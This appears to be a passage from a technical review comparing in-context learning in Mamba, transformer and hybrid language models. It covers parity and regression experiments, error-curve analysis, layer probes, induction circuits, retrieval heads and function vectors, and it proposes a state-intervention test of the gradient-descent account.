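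An ordinary gradient step learns nothing from such a prompt, because the average of $y\,x_j$ is zero for every entry $j$. But if a layer first multiplies the entries of each input in pairs, the average of $y\,x_j x_k$ is 1 for the right pair and near 0 for the other 44. With 139 examples, random fluctuations in these averages are only about 0.085, so one gradient step on the products would find the right pair. Mamba's success is therefore compatible with gradient descent on transformed inputs, though the results don't show that it works this way.

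A transformer could form the same products in its MLPs. Yet in Park and colleagues' experiments, transformers with up to 24 layers did no better than guessing after a million updates, while a two-layer Mamba solved the task. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023) had already reported the failure and noted that the gradients stayed close to zero during training, but did not determine the cause.

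In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) found that transformers learn parity quickly if they train on other tasks at the same time. The table gives the average number of updates a transformer needed to learn each task with ten-dimensional inputs. The companion tasks came from a set of two parity tasks and four kinds of regression, and the total number of prompts per update stayed the same.

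| Tasks trained together | Parity of two entries | Parity of three entries | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 1,000,000 | Over 1,000,000 | 41,100 |
| 2 | 43,900 | 82,600 | 15,800 |
| 3 | 7,100 | 14,900 | 5,800 |
| 6 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 2,400 |

Transformers trained on parity alone have therefore failed to learn it so far, but this isn't a limit on what transformers can compute or learn. Similarly, starting the network with a Mamba block makes the solution easier to find but doesn't add an ability that transformers lack. Mixing tasks also sped up Mamba's training.

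Before a model learns a task, its loss stays almost constant for a long time. During this plateau, the model uses the examples only to recognise the type of task, then gives the best answer possible from the query alone. For parity of two entries, that answer is right 55% of the time.

A model that has just left the plateau on one task learns the others faster, so Kim and colleagues conclude that the tasks share some structure that is hard to learn. They could not identify this structure. It might be a general fitting procedure such as gradient descent, but it isn't simple retrieval, because training on a retrieval task first did not help much. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that there is still no clear theory of when and how training on diverse tasks helps.

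### Longer prompts and later comparisons

In *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (2024), Grazzi, Siems and colleagues ran a similar comparison with models of about 10 million parameters. They trained each model three times and tested it on prompts longer than those in training. They removed the transformer's positional encoding because it made longer prompts harder to handle. For linear regression, they drew the 20-dimensional inputs from a distribution that varies much more in some directions than in others.

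Mamba and the transformer both came close to least squares with up to 40 examples, the number used in training. They also did so on several kinds of shifted data, such as noisy answers or queries from a different region. S4 was much worse throughout. Training on evenly spread inputs made Mamba and the transformer less robust to such shifts.

Regression performance generally got worse beyond 40 examples. Mamba's error rose substantially in all three runs, while the error of two of the three transformers hardly changed. Training with more examples widened the range in which both models did well. Training prompts for neural networks and decision trees had 100 examples, and both models kept improving for a while beyond that number. Two of the three transformers were substantially better than Mamba on decision trees, but Mamba's error rose less than the transformer's on long neural-network prompts.

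A least-squares solver would not get worse with more data, so both models must have learned something that matches least squares only near the prompt lengths they trained on. Mamba has a clear weakness at other lengths because each running sum and decay rate must suit the length of the prompt, as with the discounted average in Jiang and colleagues' trained layer.

*Probing In-Context Learning* (2025) again found that Mamba's error on linear regression came close to that of least squares, though Mamba learned more slowly at first. The paper also reports slightly worse results for a transformer with FlashAttention than for the standard version. FlashAttention computes the same attention function faster, so this gap presumably comes from rounding or differences between training runs. Gaps of similar size between architectures are therefore weak evidence that one architecture is better.

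Papers on newer recurrent layers tend to test recall and language rather than function classes. For example, *MDN* (2026) adds momentum to the delta rule and compares the result with Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Linear and a transformer. It tests associative recall, and language tasks at 400 million and 1.3 billion parameters. For regression, the DeltaNet experiments of Tian and colleagues remain more informative because they include gradient-descent baselines.

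### What error curves can rule out

An error curve plots a model's average error against the number of examples in the prompt. To see how much such a curve reveals, take noise-free regression with 20-dimensional standard Gaussian inputs, as in Park and colleagues' basic task. As a fraction of the error from always answering zero, the errors after $N$ examples are

$$\text{best single step: } \frac{d+1}{N+d+1}, \qquad \text{online, one pass: } \Big(1 - \frac{1}{d+2}\Big)^{N}, \qquad \text{least squares: } \max\Big(0,\, 1 - \frac{N}{d}\Big).$$

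The next table gives numerical values for these formulas and for a few other methods. The row for twelve steps is an approximation for large $d$ and uses the best constant step size. The transformer's errors are the ones Garg and colleagues reported for their 12-layer model.

| Method | 10 examples | 20 examples | 40 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step with step size $1/N$ | 210% | 105% | 53% |
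| One-layer Mamba, from Jiang and colleagues' formula | 69% | 52% | 35% |
| Best single gradient step | 68% | 51% | 34% |
| Online gradient descent, one pass | 63% | 39% | 16% |
| Twelve batch gradient steps | 51% | 16% | 1% |
| Trained 12-layer transformer | – | 2% | 0.06% |
| Least squares | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The best single gradient step would need about 1,030 examples to reach the error that the transformer reaches with 20, so one step can't explain the transformer's predictions. It can't explain those of deep Mamba models either, since they do about as well as transformers on this task. Twelve plain gradient steps, one for each layer, would still leave much more error than the transformer does at both 20 and 40 examples.

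The first row is "averaging", a common baseline in these papers. It is one gradient step with a poor step size, and with 20 examples it does worse than always answering zero. A model that beats it may therefore still be taking a single gradient step.

The curve is much less useful for identifying which method a model uses. The least-squares formula and the Kalman filter, which updates its estimate after each example, both give the errors in the last row. So does the delta rule with corrected write keys from Tumma and colleagues, if the penalty on large weights is negligible. The method from the previous section that solves equations built from 20 different decay rates also gives these errors, although it never forms a product $y_i x_i$. With fewer than 20 examples, its equations contain the same information about $w$ as the examples, so the smallest solution is the same. With 20 or more,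 it recovers $w$ exactly.

Noisy answers would distinguish some of these methods. The decay-rate method is less accurate than least squares on noisy data. Mamba stayed close to least squares on noisy prompts in Grazzi and colleagues' experiments, which is some evidence that it doesn't use the decay-rate method. This result doesn't help distinguish a batch solution from an online one, because the two can also agree on noisy data.

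Error curves can also show that a model has settled on the wrong method. In *Can Custom Models Learn In-Context?*, Campbell, Lojo and colleagues (2024) trained 12 architectures that mix parts of GPT-2, Llama and Mamba. They trained one GPT-2 variant, with Llama's normalisation and gated MLP, on sparse regression, where only three of the 20 weights are nonzero. On this task, a method designed for sparse weights improves on always answering zero. Most other models achieved about 93% of that improvement, but this variant achieved 75%, and training it for longer hardly helped.

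On ordinary regression, this variant's curve matched that of least squares, so it had apparently learned to fit linear functions without using the sparsity. Another variant, with the gated MLP but the original normalisation, went through the same stage but later switched to the better method. These results show that small architectural changes can affect which method a model ends up using, and that the method can change during training. They don't show how either network computes its least-squares-like answer.

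### Predictions after each layer

A model that takes one gradient step per layer should improve its prediction gradually with depth. Grazzi and colleagues looked for this by applying the model's final readout to the output of every layer. For each layer and each of 128 tasks, they fit a scale and a shift on ten extra queries, then measured the error on 40 others.

On linear and sparse regression, the error in both Mamba and the transformer fell by a roughly constant factor from layer to layer. When the target functions were neural networks, it fell gradually after the first few layers. When they were decision trees, it stayed high through more than half of the layers. Grazzi and colleagues interpret the regression results as strong evidence of an iterative solution similar to gradient descent.

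The probe results support gradual refinement, but they can't distinguish gradient descent from other methods that improve with depth. The probe measures only how close each layer's answer is to the right one, not how the layer changed it. Newton's method, for example, would also improve from layer to layer. Its error on an easy problem should eventually fall faster than by a constant factor per step, but a trained network could approximate it loosely enough to hide this. The flat stretch in the decision-tree models is also ambiguous, because the early layers may have done useful work that the final readout could not yet decode.

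The direct comparison is evidence against ordinary gradient descent as an explanation of how these models learn in context. Grazzi and colleagues ran 24 steps of gradient descent, one for each Mamba layer, and did the same with GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps. They used the best step size for each task, but Mamba and the transformer still beat both methods. Gradient descent was especially slow because the inputs varied so unevenly, a problem that a preconditioned method could avoid.

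The probes also showed that when the Mamba trained on 40 examples received 160, its middle layers reached a good answer and the later layers made it worse. The later layers must have damaged the direction of the estimate as well as its size, because the probe's scale factor would correct a uniform overshoot, such as one from a gradient method whose fixed step size is too large for the longer prompt.

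Gradual improvement also occurs on tasks unrelated to regression. *Refit the Probe* (2026) examined small Mamba, Mamba-2 and transformer models on tasks such as tracking nested brackets. In Mamba, the relevant information became readable layer by layer, while in the transformer it was readable almost from the start of training. On a parity task, Mamba's last layer went from below 60% to above 99% accuracy within about 1,500 updates. These tasks have no set of examples to fit by gradient descent, so a steady build-up over layers is not by itself evidence of in-context gradient descent.

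### From functions to language

Performance on function classes doesn't predict performance on language-like tasks very well. Park and colleagues tested the same architectures on RegBench, where each prompt contains strings from a new, randomly generated formal language and the model must continue them correctly. After long training, the transformer reached 98.9% accuracy and Mamba 87.8%. Both hybrids reached at least 99.8% in an eighth of the training time.

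On GINC, another artificial language dataset, the order was different. An LSTM scored 96.4%, Mamba 87.1%, the transformer 84.2% and MambaFormer 79.6%, although the intervals for the last three overlap. So no architecture is consistently better at in-context learning, even on synthetic tasks.

Grazzi and colleagues also tested Mamba models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text. Each prompt gave five examples of a task such as translating a word, naming a country's capital or finding the next letter of the alphabet. Accuracy rose with model size, and Mamba consistently beat RWKV, another recurrent language model, at similar sizes.

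Across the 18 tasks the paper reports, the largest Mamba, after further training on about 600 billion tokens, averaged 82.4%. Pythia 12B, a transformer with four times as many parameters, averaged 81.9%. The gap was larger on some tasks. Mamba scored 23% and Pythia 42% on finding the previous letter of the alphabet, while Mamba scored 62% and Pythia 54% on English-to-French translation.

These scores show that attention isn't necessary for few-shot learning at this scale. They provide little evidence about how well models fit functions to examples, because a model can't learn the capitals or the French words from five examples. The examples mainly identify a task the model has already learned.

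## What pretrained Mamba and hybrid language models do in context

A language model trained on text may use its state differently from the small networks that learned a gradient step. Pretrained Mamba models store pairs of tokens in a form that a gradient step could use, but the pairs that researchers have found so far help the models copy earlier text. Much few-shot learning also seems to consist of recognising a familiar task. Apparently no one has published a test of whether a pretrained state-space model performs gradient descent on the examples in its prompt.

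### Few-shot failures of pure Mamba models

Grazzi and colleagues found that Mamba can match larger transformers on simple few-shot tasks such as naming capitals. It has more trouble when the answer must follow a set format or repeat something from the prompt.

Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, trained a transformer, a Mamba and a Mamba-2, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. They tested all three on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In the standard version, the prompt lists four options and the model gives the letter of the one it selects, so guessing scores 25%. In another version, the prompt contains no options, and the model's answer is the option whose full text has the highest probability under the model.

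| Model | Letter, no examples | Letter, five examples | Full text, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 38.3% | 46.3% | 39.2% |
| Mamba | 28.6% | 28.0% | 39.3% |
| Mamba-2 | 28.9% | 29.2% | 38.2% |

The last column suggests that the three models contain about the same amount of knowledge. The pure Mamba models fail to connect an answer with its letter, and five worked examples don't help. Waleffe and colleagues suspect that these models can't easily move their information about each option into a single answer token.

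More training mostly fixes this. After 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 48.7% with five examples and the transformer 50.1%. The examples themselves still helped Mamba-2 less, by 1.5 points compared with 4.4. (The paper's text credits the 1.5-point gain to a hybrid model, but its results table shows that it belongs to pure Mamba-2. The hybrid gained 2.1.)

Mamba and Mamba-2 still made copying errors after more training. In the Phonebook task, the prompt lists names and phone numbers, gives two example lookups and then asks for one person's number. The transformer was almost always right with lists of up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training sequences. Mamba and Mamba-2 began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens. Their wrong answers usually had several correct digits in the right places. A running sum of overlapping key-value products would produce such errors, but so would most other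 ways of compressing a list into a small state.

Format errors can also make a model look worse at a task than it is. In tests for an early large hybrid, three models with 1.3 billion parameters classified film reviews after seeing examples labelled "Positive" or "Negative". The transformer scored 84.1% and pure Mamba 48.8%. Mamba often answered with phrases such as "Very Good" or "3/10", which may express the right opinion but count as wrong. A hybrid with one attention layer in every eight scored 90.9%. Twelve of its attention heads were found to attend to the labels in the examples just before the answer. Heads that copied the label format would do this, but these heads were not switched off to check.

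Waleffe and colleagues also needed only a few attention layers. Their 8-billion-parameter hybrid has 56 layers: 24 Mamba-2, 28 MLP and 4 attention. After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, it scored 53.6% on MMLU with five examples and beat the transformer on all 12 standard benchmarks in the comparison. A version trained further on long texts answered Phonebook questions perfectly with lists of over 150,000 tokens. These large gains are in copying and formatting, so they don't show that attention is necessary for fitting a function to examples.

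### An induction circuit inside one Mamba layer

The induction circuit is the best-understood copying mechanism in language models. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again, the circuit raises the model's score for B as the next token. Transformers usually do this with two attention heads in different layers. The first head copies information about A to the position of B. When A reappears, the second head uses this information to attend to B's position and copies B.

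In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) looked for the same circuit in a pretrained Mamba with 130 million parameters and 24 layers. They used path patching, which runs the model on a normal sequence and on an altered one, for example with B replaced by another token. It then copies one activation from the altered run into the normal run and lets its effect reach the output only along chosen routes. If the score for B falls sharply, that activation carried information the model needed.

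They repeated this for gaps of 8 to 128 tokens between the two appearances of A, with 128 random sequences for each measurement. The table gives the range of average changes in B's logit, the number that the model converts to a probability.

| Activation replaced | Change in the score for B |
|---|---|
| State of layer 17, just before A reappears | −8.1 to −10.2 |
| State of layer 20, just before A reappears | −0.7 to −2.0 |
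| Input to layer 17's recurrence, at B | About 0 |
| Input to layer 17's recurrence, one token after B | −9.1 to −16.8 |
| Input to layer 17's convolution, at B | −9.1 to −15.2 |
| Input to layer 17's convolution, at A | −8.3 to −11.4 |

Layer 17 therefore performs most of the computation alone. Its short convolution combines A and B, the recurrence stores the pair, and the layer reads it when A reappears. The recurrence stores the pair one token late, when the token after B arrives. Wang, Ge and colleagues saw the same delay in a task about people's names and could not explain it.

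The delay matches the timing of GRIL, the layer with a three-token window, which writes the pair $(x_t, y_t)$ when $x_{t+1}$ arrives. Mamba's write also has the right form for a gradient step, with A as the key and B as the value. But the experiment can't show that the model uses the write as a gradient step, because induction, like other recall, only looks up keys that the state already holds. Replacing the whole state also shows only that the state contains the information, not how the layer encodes it.

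Small models trained only on recall store pairs in much the same way. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained several architectures on prompts with 32 cue-answer pairs followed by one of the cues. They then changed that cue's first appearance, which normally ruins the prediction, and restored the original activation at one position at a time to see where the prediction recovered.

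In transformers, restoring the second layer's input at the position of the answer recovered performance, so the first layer must already have stored the pair there. In the widest Mamba and DeltaNet models, performance recovered only when the input was restored at the final query, so the first layer had both stored the pair and retrieved the answer. The Mamba model gave the right answer an average probability of 90.3% and the DeltaNet model 84.8%, compared with 100% for the transformer.

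Mamba's convolution again paired the cues with their answers. In nine of the ten models that had learned the task to some degree, it carried information about a cue to the next cue's position, one token after the answer. Mamba could not learn the task without a convolution of at least two tokens. Arora and colleagues did not examine DeltaNet's layers this way, so it is unknown whether error correction helped DeltaNet recall the answers.

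### Retrieval in larger models and hybrids

A convolution over four tokens can't connect a question to an answer that comes a sentence later. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, found that larger pretrained models retrieve such information in two stages. For a multiple-choice question, a "gather head" first condenses each option into its last token. An "aggregate head" in a later layer then selects the right option from these summaries. In Mamba, the counterpart of a head is a channel or group of channels with its own hidden attention matrix.

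The main method was ablation, which means switching off part of a model and measuring what it can no longer do. Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, was cut down to its first 18 layers, with only one active head in each of the last two of those. It still scored 66.3% on MMLU, but removing either head lowered the score to about 25%. Falcon-Mamba-7B, a pure Mamba model, scored 52.3% after similar pruning with just four channels in the aggregate role.

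In the remaining heads, Bick and colleagues then blocked every token-to-token connection that didn't fit the two-stage pattern. Accuracy stayed the same in Llama, Falcon-Mamba and Llamba-8B (a Mamba-2 model), which is good evidence that the pattern is sufficient for the task. Llamba was trained to imitate Llama's layers, so the match between those two is less surprising. Falcon-Mamba had no such training and is therefore stronger evidence that recurrent models develop this mechanism themselves.

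In the hybrid Zamba2-7B, the attention layers perform the aggregation. Disabling this function in nine attention heads lowered MMLU accuracy from 64.3% to 34.9%, while accuracy on tests of general knowledge stayed at about 70%. Bick and colleagues also trained Mamba-2 layers to imitate Llama's layers one at a time and assembled them into a full model, which scored 33% on MMLU. Restoring Llama's original layer 17, which uses attention, raised the score to 50%, and restoring only a single head from that layer raised it to 44%. Most other layers made little difference or lowered the score.

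The next table shows MMLU accuracy after Bick and colleagues disabled the heads that mattered most for retrieval in the complete models.

| Model | Type | All heads | 10 disabled | 30 disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Transformer | 68.1% | 61.9% | 38.7% |
| Zamba2-7B | Hybrid | 65.1% | 63.0% | 54.0% |
| Llamba-8B | Mamba-2 | 60.7% | 59.6% | 58.1% |
| Llamba-3B | Mamba-2 | 52.5% | 42.6% | 41.2% |

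They infer from Llamba-8B's slow decline that recurrent models spread retrieval over many weak heads. That may be true of this model, but Llamba-3B lost almost ten points when its first ten heads were removed. Llamba-8B also got worse at word prediction, and its perplexity on the LAMBADA benchmark rose by 82%.

Bick and colleagues see a conflict with the small recall models, where Mamba needed only one layer. They attribute it to the difference between shallow models on synthetic tasks and pretrained models on real ones. But the 130-million-parameter Mamba was also pretrained, and a single layer did most of its copying. The distance between the pieces of information seems a better explanation. The convolution can join adjacent pieces within one layer, but an earlier layer has to bring together pieces that are further apart.

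Another result from Arora and colleagues supports this. They designed a recall task in which the distance between cue and answer varies. Mamba learned this task without convolution, giving the right answer a probability of 93.4%, and in that case it used two layers, as a transformer would.

According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), attention performs the retrieval in hybrids, but the recurrent layers help determine what it retrieves. This holds whether the recurrent layers are Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet. So even when disabling attention heads destroys an ability, the recurrent layers may have contributed to it.

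None of this is much like a gradient step, which adds up contributions from every example. An aggregate head instead works well when it puts nearly all its weight on one summary.

### Function vectors

Few-shot learning also depends on identifying which task the examples demonstrate. To find where a transformer represents the task, researchers average an attention head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task, such as country to capital. This average is a function vector if adding it to the model's activations, which is called steering, makes the model perform the task on a prompt without examples.

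In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the heads that carry function vectors with induction heads in 12 transformers of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ablated heads by replacing each head's output with its average over many tasks, which removes information about the current task. Ablating function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy much more than ablating induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy no more than ablating random heads, as long as the top function-vector heads stayed intact. An induction circuit found in Mamba may therefore not explain its few-shot learning.

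Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, looked for function vectors in models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They used two pure SSMs, three transformers and two hybrids. One hybrid, Hymba, runs attention and Mamba side by side in every layer, and the other, Zamba2, alternates them. They tested one of the transformers, Gemma, only on its answers. Of their 33 datasets, 17 rely on knowledge from training, such as capitals and translations, and the other 16 involve judging a text, for example its sentiment.

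The first experiment changed the labels in the examples. In the flipped version of the text tasks, one label consistently replaces another in both the examples and the correct answers, so "hate" might become "non-hate". The scores below are F1, averaged over the possible answers and ranging from 0 to 100, for prompts with 0 or 16 examples.

| Model | Knowledge tasks, 0 → 16 | Text tasks, 0 → 16 | Flipped text tasks, 0 → 16 |
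|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (transformer) | 24.8 → 68.0 | 33.8 → 48.6 | 37.7 → 40.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (transformer) | 36.1 → 69.6 | 27.7 → 38.1 | 38.5 → 44.4 |
| Gemma-3-1B (transformer) | 24.2 → 72.7 | 28.7 → 37.9 | 35.6 → 43.6 |
| Hymba-1.5B (hybrid) | 23.1 → 60.4 | 32.9 → 39.6 | 34.6 → 42.3 |
| Zamba2-1.2B (hybrid) | 25.0 → 62.6 | 34.5 → 35.0 | 34.4 → 40.9 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 13.9 → 62.4 | 34.6 → 36.4 | 35.2 → 42.4 |
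| Mamba2-1.3B | 20.5 → 60.7 | 34.1 → 34.5 | 35.8 → 40.3 |

Every model gained a lot on the knowledge tasks, but Mamba and Mamba-2 gained little on the normal text tasks. Wrongly formatted answers can't be the reason, because Wang, Tse and Zhu compared only the scores of the allowed answers.

The flipped tasks are the most relevant to gradient descent, since the model has to learn the new labels from the examples. Mamba gained 7.2 points on them and Mamba-2 gained 4.5, so both can learn an unfamiliar rule to some extent. But the test is weaker than it seems because six of the seven models agreed more with the flipped labels than with the true ones even without examples, so the examples had little prior knowledge to overcome.

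Wang, Tse and Zhu ranked each head by how much its average output raised the score of the right answer in prompts with shuffled labels. They steered the models with the vectors from the top 2% to 20% of heads, and separately ablated the same heads.

On the knowledge tasks, steering clearly improved the transformers, Mamba and both hybrids, but hardly changed Mamba-2. Ablation hurt Mamba-2 about as much as the other models. The paper plots these effects but doesn't state their size. On the text tasks, steering had smaller and less consistent effects, and steering the Mamba parts of the hybrids worsened the hybrids' performance.

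In both hybrids, the important heads were mainly in the attention layers. This is more striking in Zamba2, where only 192 of the 2,560 heads are attention heads, than in Hymba, where attention heads outnumber Mamba heads by 25 to 1. Mamba layers still matter in Hymba, where ablating the first layer's Mamba head hurt performance on the knowledge tasks more than ablating any other single head.

Wang, Tse and Zhu conclude that Mamba-2 learns in context by some means other than function vectors. Their comparison with Mamba is too rough to establish this, because they count each of Mamba's 48 layers as one head, while Mamba-2 has 64 heads in every layer. The top 4% of heads is therefore one layer in Mamba but 122 small heads in Mamba-2. If a layer of Mamba-2 spreads information about the task over most of its heads, no single head will rank highly. Wang, Tse and Zhu themselves suggest that Mamba-2's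 heads may be too small to represent a task.

They also steered whole layers, which is a fairer comparison, and noted a clear effect in Mamba's middle layers but described none for Mamba-2. Their explanation could therefore still be right. Another problem with ranking heads is that the highest-ranked heads may be only one of several sets that could perform the task. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) raises this concern about interpretability research and examines it in Mamba-2.

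Function vectors are weak evidence for gradient descent. Suppose a layer has taken a gradient step and stores the result in its state $S$. Its output for a query $q$ is $Sq$, and the function vector is the average output over many queries, $S\bar{q}$, where $\bar{q}$ is the average query. For regression with inputs of mean zero, $\bar{q}$ is zero and so is the function vector. Even when the function vector isn't zero, steering adds the same vector for every query, so it can't supply the part of the answer that depends on the query.

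Steering works for capitals because later layers already store the capitals and need only a signal for which task to perform. A model could still use something like a gradient step to infer the task from its examples, but the success of steering doesn't show this, and Mamba-2's failure to respond to steering doesn't rule it out.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would need a task that the model can't recognise from its training, such as made-up labels that follow a new linear rule in every prompt. The model would also have to improve with more examples, since otherwise there would be no in-context learning to explain.

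The next requirement is to measure what the layers write and read. Mamba-2's state update for one head is

$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + \Delta_t\, v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t\, q_t ,$$

where $k_t$ is $B_t$, $q_t$ is $C_t$ and $v_t$ is the head's input after the convolution. Researchers can record all of these exactly. Finding a product of $v_t$ and $k_t$ proves nothing, because the architecture always writes one. The gradient-descent account makes more specific predictions. The key should represent an example's input and the value its answer, and $k_i^\top q$ should rise and fall with the similarity between that input and the query.

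The small layer that Jiang and colleagues trained meets these conditions. In a text model, the relevant write might come one token after the answer, as it does in the induction circuit. Measurements would therefore have to cover the tokens around the answer.

These vectors then give a prediction. If the researchers change the answer in example $i$, so that its value changes from $v_i$ to $v_i'$, the state and the output should change by

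$$\delta S = \beta_i\,(v_i' - v_i)\,k_i^\top, \qquad \delta o = \beta_i\,(v_i' - v_i)\,(k_i^\top q),$$

where $\beta_i$ is $\Delta_i$ times all the later decay factors. Testing many queries is essential because different algorithms predict different patterns. To illustrate this, take the regression prompt from earlier, with inputs $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, and raise the first answer by 1. The table shows how much the prediction changes with a step size of $1/3$ for the batch step and $1/2$ for online gradient descent. "Lookup" copies the answer of an identical input, if there is one, and $c$ is a constant.

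| Query | One batch step | Online gradient descent | Least squares | Lookup | Function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1/3 | +1/4 | +2/3 | +1 | $c$ |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −1/4 | −1/3 | 0 | $c$ |
| (−1, 0) | −1/3 | −1/4 | −2/3 | 0 | $c$ |
| (1, 2) | +1/3 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 | $c$ |

Each method predicts a distinct pattern across the four queries. On the first query alone, every method predicts an increase (if $c$ is positive), and the sizes of those increases would be hard to compare in a language model whose output scale is unknown.

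The final requirement is to intervene on the state by adding the calculated $\delta S$ just before the query, leaving the prompt unchanged, and running the rest of the model. If the model uses its state as the account predicts, its answers should shift in the same pattern as when the example itself changes. Doubling $\delta S$ should roughly double a small shift, while adding a change of the same size along an unrelated key should have little effect. The path-patching experiment on induction came close to this test, but it replaced the whole state with one from another prompt instead of adding a calculated change.

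A failed intervention would be hard to interpret. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), steering only the recurrent state of Mamba-3 produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials. Steering both the state and the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, never produced it. Researchers would therefore need to confirm first that swapping in the whole state from a prompt with different examples changes the answers. If that had no effect, the failure of a small calculated change would not show whether the model uses gradient descent.

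If a deep model takes several gradient steps, its later layers should write the remaining error instead of the original answer, so their value vectors should shrink for examples that earlier layers already predict well. In a hybrid, the attention layers can read the examples directly, bypassing the recurrent state. Holding the attention outputs fixed during the intervention would isolate what the recurrent layers do, but it would also block any effect they have by changing what attention retrieves.
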